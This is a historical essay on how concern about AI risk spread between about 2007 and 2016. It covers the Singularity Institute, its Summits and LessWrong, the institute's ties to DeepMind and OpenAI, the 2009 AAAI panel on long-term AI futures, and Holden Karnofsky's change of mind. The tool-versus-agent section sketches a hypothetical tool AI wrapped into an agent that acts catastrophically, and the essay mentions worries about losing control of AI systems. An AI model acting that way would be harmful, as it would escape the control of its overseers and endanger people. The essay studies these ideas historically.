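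This rules out the strongest version of the stigma claim, that respectable AI researchers would have nothing to do with the singularitarians' work. Two of the best-known people in the field cited Yudkowsky before the deep-learning breakthroughs of 2012, while his employer still had "singularity" in its name. They may have learned of the argument through the institute. Norvig spoke at its conference in 2007, as did Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 warning that even a chess program could be a danger is also in the textbook.

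However, a few pages in a textbook take little effort to write, and they don't amount to a research programme. In 2011 Karnofsky told the staff that the people best placed to judge their arguments seemed mostly to ignore them. This is compatible with the textbook coverage, since researchers could know about the argument and find it worth teaching, yet see no reason to devote their own careers to it.

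### The Singularity Summits

Norvig gave his 2007 talk at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference the institute ran from 2006 to 2012. The institute started it at Stanford with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began charging fees and taking sponsorship.

The Summit speakers were a strange mixture. The first Summit had Bostrom, Kurzweil, Eric Drexler and the Extropian Max More, but also the Stanford roboticist Sebastian Thrun, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The roboticist Rodney Brooks spoke in 2007. In 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter shared a programme with Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for a cure for ageing. The 2010 Summit had the neural-network pioneer Terry Sejnowski, an expert on parrot intelligence, and the magician James Randi. By 2012 the speakers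 included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

This list shows that the name didn't repel everyone with a reputation to protect. But people accept invitations to speak for many reasons. Karnofsky told the staff that many impressive people had spoken at the Summit but few had endorsed the institute's mission. Someone could attend for two days, hear talks about longer lives and talking parrots, and leave without realizing that the organizers thought AI might kill everyone.

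Press coverage is mixed evidence for the stigma claim. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the first Summit as a coming-out party for transhumanism, which is what we would expect if the claim were true. But a year later Fox News ran a report headlined "Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans", and its readers would have thought the concern was a scientific one.

Reinhart thought the coverage would reduce the stigma. He believed that people find an unfamiliar idea less shocking each time they meet it in a respectable magazine, and that experts who want to help but are "afraid of social condemnation" become more willing to do so. This is close to Alexander's respectability cascade, with the conference speeding up the process. Reinhart named no expert whom the Summit had reassured in this way, and a critic would find it just as hard to name experts it had kept away, because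 people rarely explain why they didn't attend a conference. The Summit's effect on acceptance among AI researchers is therefore uncertain. At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University. Joshua Fox approved of the sale in a LessWrong post because he thought the Summit had always been off-topic.

### LessWrong and the people it brought in

The institute's other way of reaching people began as a recruitment plan. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about how to think rationally. A few years later he began writing it in earnest as a series of posts, now known as the Sequences, on Overcoming Bias, a blog Hanson had launched in 2006. In February 2009 he used those posts to start LessWrong.

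It worked roughly as he had hoped. In a list of its 2009 accomplishments, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue" for recruitment and reported that many of its visiting fellows had first discovered it there. Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began publishing online in 2010, also attracted donors. The institute later asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, and four named the novel.

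An organization has reason to exaggerate its own recruiting success, but there is outside evidence too. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) is a blog post by a charity analyst whose readers kept asking about the institute. The analyst knew about AI risk only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a talk with the institute's president, Michael Vassar. If someone whose job was to look for the best ways to do good had heard about AI risk from nobody else by June 2010, other sources can't have been reaching donors very well.

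Jaan Tallinn of Skype is the clearest case of these channels bringing in both a person and his fortune. After reading Yudkowsky, he wanted to know whether the argument was sound. The staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal and couldn't find one. They wanted the story to impress Karnofsky, but if it's accurate, Tallinn weighed the argument on its merits and didn't care that the people making it were unusual. In December 2010, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts to the institute up to $125,000. Tallinn also spoke at the last two Summits.

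Tallinn also helped to spread the discussion. In May and June 2011 he corresponded with Karnofsky about the institute's work, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on their first call. Chris Olah, another future Anthropic co-founder, spoke at the 2012 Summit. Some of the people who would later run AI companies were therefore in contact with this small circle when few others discussed AI risk, though this does not show that the institute convinced them of anything.

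By 2010 the institute gave readers who became worried an organization to fund and people to argue with, so they could act on their concern the same week. Tallinn might have found the subject without the institute, by reading Good or hearing Bostrom speak, but Good's 1965 article couldn't have offered him either one.

### The line to DeepMind and OpenAI

The institute also influenced people who started AI companies. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Legg had the closest ties to the people around the institute. He had written his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, under Hutter, and in August 2010 he and Hassabis spoke at the Summit in San Francisco.

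*How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, an excerpt in *Wired* from Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist*, reports that Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early investments in AI, inspired a co-founder of DeepMind and helped connect the company with Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits him with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

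The date matters for the capability claim because in 2010 neural networks hadn't yet had the success with images that would change most researchers' minds about them. A company that aimed at general AI had little to show an ordinary investor, but Thiel had been funding an institute on the subject for four years. Investors and founders like these believed in general AI before working systems gave them evidence for it, and the singularitarian connection helped such a company reach an investor.

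The institute's link to OpenAI is less direct and runs through DeepMind, which the institute had helped to find funding. Hagey describes how Thiel's complaint that technology was stagnating pushed Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, towards "hard tech", including AI. Thiel and Altman also talked about how fast DeepMind was progressing, and these talks contributed to the idea of OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind.

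Altman himself has given Yudkowsky more credit, writing in a post of February 3, 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had got many people at OpenAI and elsewhere interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

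Altman had a motive to say this. Yudkowsky was publicly accusing companies like his of endangering everyone, and thanking him was a good way to embarrass him. Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reports this as Altman's real opinion, while *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that he may have been trolling. The remark about the prize may well have been a joke. But the statement about DeepMind's funding agrees with Hagey's reporting, and Altman was one of the few people who would know about the decision to start OpenAI. "More than anyone else" is harder to believe, since it ranks an introduction to an investor above the work of the scientists who made the systems. Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* (2025), a review of Hagey's book, goes further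 and calls Yudkowsky the reputed founder of the field of AGI, though he did not found it.

There was stigma here too, but it attached to people who wanted to build AGI as well as to those who feared it. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman's recollection that it's "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. Founders often like to present themselves as former outsiders, so he may be exaggerating. If he's broadly right, AI researchers were avoiding the whole subject of human-level machines, and even a group that warned about them in sober language would have struggled to get a hearing. Altman got past this by recruiting Ilya Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program behind the breakthrough of 2012. Researchers could take an AGI company seriously when one of their own best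 people had joined it, and the Singularity Institute never had anyone of that standing.

### Whether it helped

The founders of AI companies who listened to Yudkowsky accepted that machines could become much cleverer than people and that this would matter more than almost anything else, and then set out to build such machines. The institute had itself spent a decade planning to build the first superintelligence so that nobody careless would. Anyone who accepted that reasoning, and thought their own team more careful than the competition, had a reason to start a company.

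The institute was careful about sharing technical results but much less careful about spreading enthusiasm. In 2011 Karnofsky suggested that it could prove its competence by selling inventions in harmless areas such as speech recognition. The staff were reluctant, because knowledge that helps with AI in general could help someone build the dangerous kind. But explaining why superintelligence would be the most powerful thing ever made will also make some listeners want it more than they fear it.

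*Open AI Dangerous Technology* recounts a podcast from early 2023 in which Yudkowsky described his despair after OpenAI's creation. He had wept alone at night over the choice he thought humanity had made, and had concluded, "We will not rise above." In March 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He had wanted people to believe in the danger so that they would avoid it, and by that standard he had failed with the founders who believed in it and went ahead.

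His defenders can reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway. Hassabis and Legg had their plans before they met Thiel, and another investor might have backed them a year or two later. Founders who had heard the warning may also have behaved better than others would have, and DeepMind's insistence on an ethics board when it sold itself to Google is a small sign of this. But neither reply shows that the introduction made anyone safer, and a delay of a year or two might have been valuable if safety research was behind.

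Whatever their effect on safety, the companies affected the acceptance of AI risk in a way that the institute's own papers never did. Systems from DeepMind and OpenAI later impressed researchers and officials who had never heard of the Extropians. The capability claim rests on the assumption that such progress would have happened whoever gave the warnings. But if Hagey and Altman are right about how the companies began, some of that progress came sooner because of the people who gave the warnings.

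## The AI profession's first official response, 2008 to 2010

In 2008, while the Singularity Institute was running its Summits, AI researchers' professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), began to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Until then, it had paid almost no attention to the social effects of its members' work, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015). The AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which gave the profession's first official response to these concerns.

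### Why the panel met

Horvitz explained his reasons for the panel in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). No striking new AI system had prompted it, but he had felt that researchers would sooner or later have to make some kind of statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people who feared intelligent machines. He thought technologists were replacing religion, with ideas that resembled the Rapture, in which God takes believers up to heaven. He had been friendly with I. J. Good, who called many of his own ideas "partly baked". Horvitz told Khatchadourian that people outside the field now studied Good's article like a Bible. He wanted to know whether researchers could do anything in advance, even if they thought the scenarios crazy.

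AAAI's official description of the panel's task mentions both Good's intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge's singularity. The panel was to respond to concerns about loss of human control and to address the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties.

So popular talk of a singularity may well have led the profession to discuss AI risk sooner. This supports the carrier claim, and the timing is hard to explain with the capability claim, since researchers in 2008 were disappointed with their own progress. But the credit goes mostly to Ray Kurzweil's bestseller and the publicity around it. Horvitz doesn't seem to have had in mind the Singularity Institute's more careful writing about the danger.

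Barbara Grosz, a member of the panel, traced Stanford's long-running programme of reports on AI back to it in a 2015 talk, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The donors' list of topics for that programme included loss of control of AI systems.

### The members and the meeting

The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell. Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit, were also members. Neither the textbook author Stuart Russell nor anyone from the Singularity Institute was on the panel. Wallach and Allen, who had just published a book on how to build machines that behave morally, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended.

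The members divided into three subgroups:

- **Pace, concerns, control and guidelines**, under David McAllester, dealt with the long-term fears.
- **Potentially disruptive advances**, under Milind Tambe, dealt with nearer problems.
- **Ethical and legal challenges**, under David Waltz, dealt with matters such as liability.

After months of phone calls and emails, the researchers met on February 21 and 22, 2009, at Asilomar on the Californian coast. Horvitz chose the place partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. But the biologists, who had learned to modify genes a few years earlier, met during a moratorium on some of their experiments, while the AI researchers had nothing comparable to stop.

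In July the panel presented its findings at a large AI conference in Pasadena. Campbell (2009) covered the presentation in *Smart machines*, a *New Scientist* report. The panel members all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. They also accepted that a runaway chain of self-improving machines was theoretically possible. Most doubted it would happen in the foreseeable future because no current project looked likely to produce a system that could improve itself.

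### The interim report

The chairs published an interim report in August. No final report had appeared by 2012, when a book of essays on the singularity reprinted *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

The original *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) introduced the long-term fears as "concerns expressed by lay people" and popularized by science fiction. It divided popular expectations into utopia, represented by Kurzweil and others, and catastrophe, which came from novels and films about robots that escape control. This division had no obvious place for a scientist who expected superhuman machines and feared them. The description of the panel's task had mentioned both Good and Vinge, but the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, named neither, although they used Good's phrase "intelligence explosion". A reader new to the subject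 wouldn't have learned that Good and Norbert Wiener had worried about control decades earlier.

The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

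Yet the panel asked for research that later AI safety researchers would recognize as their own subject. Its members agreed on the value of better methods for understanding and verifying what a complex system might do, so that fewer outcomes would be unexpected. Some also wanted clearer definitions of "intelligence explosion" and the different forms one could take. The chairs thought this technical work would help people understand how likely such events were and what risks they carried.

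These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because the panel wanted to tell the public that the probability was low before anyone had done the research that might show what it was. The chairs also said the scientists had reasons for feeling comfortable, but didn't explain them. The report is only a few pages long, so the discussions may have been better than this summary, which was all the public had.

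The panel was more willing to act early on crime. The chairs knew of no criminals or hostile governments who had used AI to study people and deceive them, but they recommended work on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Tom Mitchell gave Campbell the reasoning: "If we could do it, they could." Researchers could see how to build a virus that impersonated its victim, but not a machine that redesigned itself. This fits the capability claim well. Defenders of the stigma claim can answer that computer crime was already a respectable subject, but the simpler explanation is that the panel took a threat more seriously when its members knew how to build it.

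### Boundary work or a fair judgement

Much of the report looks like what Thomas Gieryn called boundary work. The chairs contrasted a "panel of experts" with futurists and science-fiction authors, and proposed that the experts educate everyone else. With his remark about the Rapture, Horvitz associated believers in a singularity with religion, much as John Tyndall had done with his opponents in the 1870s.

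Researchers also had an interest in protecting their work from public opposition. Paul Berg, who had organized the biologists' meeting in 1975, told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. In a 2015 talk, Grosz asked whether anxiety about losing control of machines might "lead to a shutdown of important AI research". The question was the Stanford programme's, not the panel's, but four panel members sat on the committee that ran the programme.

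But the evidence in 2009 gave researchers good reason to doubt that superhuman machines would arrive soon. They were still struggling to make computers tell everyday objects apart. The advances that The New York Times thought might alarm its readers included a robot that could open doors and find an electrical outlet to recharge itself. Tom Dietterich, a panel member from Oregon State University, pointed out that much AI research aimed for "idiot-savants" that were good at one narrow task, rather than for general intelligence. In a comment printed with the 2012 version of the report, Itamar Arel suggested that the panel's conclusions reflected the field's disappointment at not having had a breakthrough. Arel thought one might come fairly soon, possibly with help from deep learning, and that dismissing human-level AI could prove a historic mistake.

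However, slow progress is evidence about when such machines will arrive, but it doesn't show that people would be able to control them. A researcher could have expected human-level AI in 2100 and still thought that controlling it would be very hard. The chairs expressed scepticism about both an intelligence explosion and loss of control, but gave no separate argument about control. Some estimates were also as low as 20 years, which made it hard to justify reassuring everyone on the grounds that the machines were far away.

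The panel's doubts about timing therefore seem reasonable given the evidence. Its confidence about control is easier to explain as boundary work, or as a conclusion its members reached without considering the question closely. The stigma claim is most plausible here as an explanation of why the report presented a worry with a scientific history as a worry of the public.

### McAllester's dissent

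The most prominent dissenter was McAllester, who led the subgroup on control and headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a computer science institute. He told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable saying "we are ninety-nine per cent certain that we are safe for fifty years", because it felt like hubris. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion quite unlikely before 2059 could still agree with McAllester that nobody knew enough to rule it out.

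McAllester himself thought it might come much sooner. In July 2009 he told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that a singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually, according to Fortnow's blog post about the conversation (Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*). He expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. An "AI chain reaction" would follow, in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same.

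Fortnow rejected the idea on its merits, because he thought human self-awareness and reasoning were beyond anything a machine could do. But he also complained that the New York Times article about the panel read "a bit like a bad science fiction story", even though he knew several of the members and thought them reasonable people. The subject was still associated with science fiction even when respected researchers discussed it.

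McAllester's position counts against a strong version of the stigma claim. He used the word "singularity" with colleagues, yet his professional society had chosen him to lead its discussion of the long-term dangers. But he had a secure job, so his case can't show what a graduate student would have risked by talking the same way. He remained interested in the subject, and the slides for his deep-learning course, McAllester (2024), *AI Safety*, open a lecture with a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

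He may not have been quite alone on the panel. Grosz's 2015 slides list differences of opinion among AI researchers about loss of control as an issue the field had to address. But opinion had shifted by then, and hindsight may have affected her account. Under the panel's findings, for instance, she lists deep learning as a technical surprise, but the interim report doesn't mention deep learning.

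### Selman's account of what changed

About five years after the panel, Selman gave a talk on why the mood had changed. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside AI, and researchers had found them "too alarmist" and perhaps over-hyped. Since then, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, which Selman attributed to a series of events, above all that "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)".

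Selman explained that perception mattered so much because researchers had spent decades developing methods for planning, search and reasoning that relied on some other system to detect the machine's surroundings. No system could do this well. Selman said that even Stanley, the Stanford car that drove itself in 2005, went around "blind". Once deep learning let machines see and hear, researchers could apply these older methods to the real world. Selman also noted that few people had predicted this advance. The main ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed vastly more data and computing power, and many researchers had given up on them.

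The panel co-chair's account of 2009 gives the stigma claim some support, because he remembered the warnings as alarmist and as coming from "outside AI". But "outside AI" describes physicists and economists as well as transhumanists, and a warning can be alarmist because of what it predicts, whoever makes it. His account of the later change supports the capability claim more directly. He named an advance in AI as the main reason his colleagues had reconsidered, and he didn't mention a better spokesman or a new name for the problem. However, scientists prefer to say that evidence persuaded them, and they may not notice how much the opinions of respected colleagues affected them.

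The two halves are consistent if researchers paid little attention to the warnings because of their source, then found them harder to ignore once machine vision improved. In that case, the stigma could have delayed acceptance before about 2012, but we can't tell by how much, because people were also less interested while AI was still weak.

Selman's later interviews are also closer to the capability claim. He told Khatchadourian that the mood at the time of the panel had been "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said he had always thought of AI as a fairly academic discipline with no direct effect on society. A researcher with that attitude would have had little interest in AI risk, however respected the people warning about it. By 2021, when Selman was president of AAAI, he said in the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises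 and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that he had learned never to say deep learning couldn't do something, because a few years later it would surprise him by doing it.

In his slides, Selman recommended building safeguards into AI systems and summed this up as "Friendly AI by design", with Russell's name in brackets. The term "Friendly AI" came from the singularitarian Eliezer Yudkowsky, as Russell had acknowledged in his own textbook, but Selman's slide left out Yudkowsky's name. The omission is a small sign that the source of an idea still mattered.

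The same progress didn't persuade every member of the panel. Dietterich had said in 2009 that the singularity was perhaps "not the biggest of our worries". At a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, researchers were much readier to discuss the danger. Two months later, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) reported that Dietterich welcomed new money for AI safety but still thought mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks were more realistic than machines running amok. Another member, Oren Etzioni, was calling the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex" that year. He told Khatchadourian that he wouldn't rule out being wrong about the rate of progress, but wanted to see the evidence.

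### Chalmers on academic neglect

While AI researchers were discussing how to reassure the public, the philosopher David Chalmers was trying to interest academics in the same argument. He wrote in 2010 that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers should have found the singularity fascinating, but that most hadn't. He suggested that its "highly speculative flavor" might explain their resistance, which he called a shame. He listed exceptions, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organized symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

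An academic who avoids a speculative subject because it is hard to study or publish on isn't responding to stigma, and may not care who else is interested in it. Bostrom gave Khatchadourian an explanation closer to the stigma claim. He said the subject had traditionally belonged to "cranks", and that academics didn't want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". Bostrom had spent years trying to make these ideas respectable, so he knew the problem well, but he also had a motive to blame prejudice for the neglect of his subject.

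Chalmers made the argument harder to dismiss by allowing more time for it. He divided it into three steps: people will build machines that match human intelligence, these will lead to machines cleverer than any person, and those will lead to machines vastly cleverer still. Each step holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. He allowed centuries for the first step, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100 and many advocates of the singularity expected it within decades. The panel's disappointment with recent progress was therefore no objection to his version of the argument.

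The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* held a symposium on Chalmers's article, and in his reply Chalmers acknowledged 26 contributions. He had said that his main themes weren't new and that he wanted to bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. The symposium was under way before deep learning had changed many researchers' minds, so a respected speaker and a more careful presentation could get the argument a hearing without advances in AI, as the stigma claim predicts. But the symposium took place in a journal about consciousness, and contributors could discuss an intelligence explosion at length without believing in one or changing what they worked on.

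## Holden Karnofsky's change of mind, 2007 to 2016

Academics who ignored the argument for AI risk rarely explained why. Holden Karnofsky, who rejected the argument for years and later became the largest funder of work on the problem, wrote long accounts of both positions.

In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. One of its projects, GiveWell Labs, grew into the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky's fullest account of his change of mind is Open Philanthropy's 2016 retrospective, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. It is one person's recollection, but readers can check much of it against his blog post, interview, correspondence and critique from 2010 to 2012.

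### An interested sceptic

Karnofsky heard about AI risk in 2007 from people in Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle, such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. He found the subject fascinating and thought it deserved more attention than it was getting. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values.

Karnofsky, a charity analyst, wrote about the Singularity Institute on the GiveWell blog in June 2010. He called it "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but didn't think the institute was a good use of a donor's money. In February 2011 he told its staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence. He was trying to decide whether to tell the institute's existing donors to keep giving or to stop.

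So he accepted the main premises at least four years before he put any money into the problem. He held back because he disputed parts of the argument, doubted the institute's competence, and gave great weight to its poor reputation among people who seemed qualified to judge it.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky (2012) set out all three kinds of reason in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long post published on LessWrong in May 2012. He began with the merits, supposing that the institute had designed a superintelligence according to its theory of friendliness and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because nobody could have tested the theory before the world's fate depended on it. He was equally sure that the theory would prove irrelevant, since more limited AI systems would probably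 transform the world, or the study of the problem, before anyone needed it.

His best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the user the best one. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky pointed out that nearly all software worked as a tool, or could easily be made to, and he expected the same of very intelligent software. A tool would have no goal of its own and therefore no motive to deceive anyone. People could use it to work out how to build a safe agent. He argued that by assuming advanced AI had to be an agent, the institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

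He had already raised the idea with Jaan Tallinn of Skype, one of the institute's donors. In their correspondence, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagreed about how long a tool would remain a tool. Tallinn thought somebody could turn it into an agent by adding a trivial program that kept asking it what to do next and then did it. Such a program might ask which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought people would avoid anything so obviously unsafe. Dario Amodei raised a broader doubt on their first call. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei suspected that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever researchers eventually built.

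Luke Muehlhauser (2012), the institute's executive director, answered the critique that summer in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He argued that agents would be more powerful than tools, so people would have strong reasons to build them. Even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. He added that tools had hidden dangers too, and that the world would need specialists in AI safety whichever kind it built. A systems administrator commented under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that once one of his programs answered a question reliably, he gave it the power to act with as little human input as possible, because he had other work to do.

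This was a real disagreement about how machines would work, and it would have been the same if a Stanford professor had run the institute. Part of Karnofsky's delay therefore had nothing to do with stigma. His objection later weakened partly because of progress in AI. By 2016 he had learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. These methods suggested to him that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool, and that people would find it very hard to see how either reached its answers. He had known of both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely. This fits the capability claim, although Karnofsky ranked what he learned about AI methods below what he learned about the experts.

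### An organization that was hard to fund

Karnofsky's second group of objections concerned the institute itself. He pointed out that the 2009 theft had cost it more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time writing blog posts and training people to be rational, rather than working on AI or the theory of friendliness. They and their supporters also seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no inventions, prizes or successful businesses to support this. In his retrospective he added another reason for doubt. The staff had thought they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

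Karnofsky advised donors not to support an organization merely because it was the only one working on their cause. He suggested they put their money into a fund and wait for a better group to appear. He thought this would do more for the institute's mission than donating to the institute.

Muehlhauser had read a draft of the critique and agreed with most of its complaints about past management. In the comments under it, he recalled that he had phoned the institute's advisors when he took over, and most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that he had since solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended and doing it. Yudkowsky commented that he had never been able to run the organization and had known it, but that the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either.

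These failings would have put off even a donor who was fully convinced of the danger. They differ from stigma, because a sober, well-connected charity that lost a fifth of its budget to theft would also have trouble raising money. But they do qualify the carrier claim. When only one or two organizations work on a problem, a donor who distrusts them may not fund any work on it.

### The argument from silence

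Karnofsky's third reason was the one he later called most important. He felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas himself, so he looked at who endorsed them. The Open Philanthropy retrospective sets out his reasoning, which went roughly like this:

1. The more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community of people has deep expertise in it, and credentials to show for it.
2. There should therefore be experts on the dangers of advanced AI, and the institute's staff didn't seem to be those experts.
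3. Few or no people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments.
4. The easiest explanation was that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to reply.

Many of the people Karnofsky spoke to found the institute's views "wacky" or "silly", and he assumed that ideas with so little support usually lacked it for a reason. In 2011 he told Tallinn that he would change his mind if somebody persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better". The institute's friends named Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil as supporters, but Karnofsky didn't think they met this standard, because he had watched both men speak at the Singularity Summit and thought they disagreed with the institute about the danger.

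The experts' silence also affected how Karnofsky judged the arguments themselves. When he described the tool idea to friends in technical fields, they often found it natural. He concluded that experts probably had the same objection but hadn't voiced it, and that this was why they hadn't endorsed the institute. Their silence therefore made his main argument about machines seem stronger to him, while the argument gave him a possible explanation for their silence.

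In 2012 Muehlhauser, the institute's director, admitted that it had few impressive endorsements and, as far as he knew, hadn't tried very hard to get them. He did mention the pages on Friendly AI in Russell and Norvig's textbook. He said the work was difficult partly because the mission "pattern-matches to science fiction and apocalyptic religion", and he conceded that the institute had acquired "some bad reputation" that a new organization could start without. He thus accepted a mild form of the stigma claim, but still thought it better to reform the institute than to replace it.

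Karnofsky's inference was sensible for an outsider. Most people have to judge technical disputes by what the experts say, and an idea that every expert ignores is usually bad. The weak point is the fourth step, because experts are also silent about arguments they have never considered.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the experts considered the argument and rejected it, considered it and agreed, or never considered it. Suppose too that they would stay publicly silent 10% of the time if they agreed and 90% of the time otherwise. If they are silent, the outsider should lower the chance that they agree from 33% to about 5%. The other two possibilities each rise to about 47%, so the silence doesn't help the outsider tell whether the experts rejected the argument or never considered it.

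Stigma makes silence even less informative. If fear kept experts who agreed quiet 60% of the time, an expert's silence would lower the chance that they agreed only to 25%. An outsider who didn't know about the fear would be too confident that silent experts disagreed.

### What the silence meant

Karnofsky began to doubt his explanation after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked in AI. He gathered from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions, or reluctant to discuss them "for fear of appearing unserious to others", and didn't necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing the danger.

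He had also kept talking to the institute, by then called MIRI. In October 2013 he discussed its plans with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). The three met again in January 2014 to compare their views on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, *Conversation on existential risk*, 2014). That month he and his colleagues began a preliminary investigation of AI risk and talked to a few AI researchers. By June he suspected that the field had no good reason for its inactivity and that action might well help.

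The reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, convinced Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. No AI researcher he came across used his distinction between tools and agents. By early 2015 he believed that the risk was real and that he had misread the experts' silence.

His new explanation was that there were no experts of the kind he had been looking for. The problem combined technical and social questions, had no direct bearing on any practical problem of the day, and didn't belong to any branch of computer science. A successful machine-learning researcher might never have had the time or inclination to think about it. Karnofsky knew of nobody who had clearly put more thought into it than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI, whom he had earlier discounted for lacking expertise.

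This supports both the stigma claim and the carrier claim. The institute's reputation helped keep a major donor away, and researchers' fear of seeming unserious contributed to the silence that he misread. Karnofsky himself wasn't especially afraid of associating with an odd community, since he enjoyed its blogs and attended the 2011 Summit. But he was waiting for approval from researchers, some of whom were afraid, so stigma among researchers could delay a donor who didn't share it.

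However, Karnofsky's objections in 2012 were to extraordinary claims from people with few achievements and no expert support. None concerned cryonics, immortality or a belief in a coming singularity, so the stigma in this case wasn't specifically about transhumanism. He could have said the same about ambitious amateurs with no transhumanist beliefs. Other people may have called the ideas "wacky" because of their transhumanist associations, but he doesn't say so. He also doesn't say how many researchers were afraid to speak and how many were uninterested and would have been silent even if the subject had been respectable.

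The evidence for the carrier claim is more direct. Karnofsky learned of the problem from people around the institute, and nine years later he still couldn't name anyone outside this small group who had clearly thought about it more. There was no established field he could have consulted instead. He was surprised that such an important issue had received so little attention, and he attributed much of that attention to effective altruists, a community that overlapped heavily with the readers of LessWrong.

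There are reasons to be cautious about this account. Karnofsky learned what AI researchers thought largely from friends who described their colleagues, which is weaker evidence than a survey. By 2016 he also had a change of policy to justify. He was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and he acknowledged that his changing social circle had influenced him, though he thought the influence was minor.

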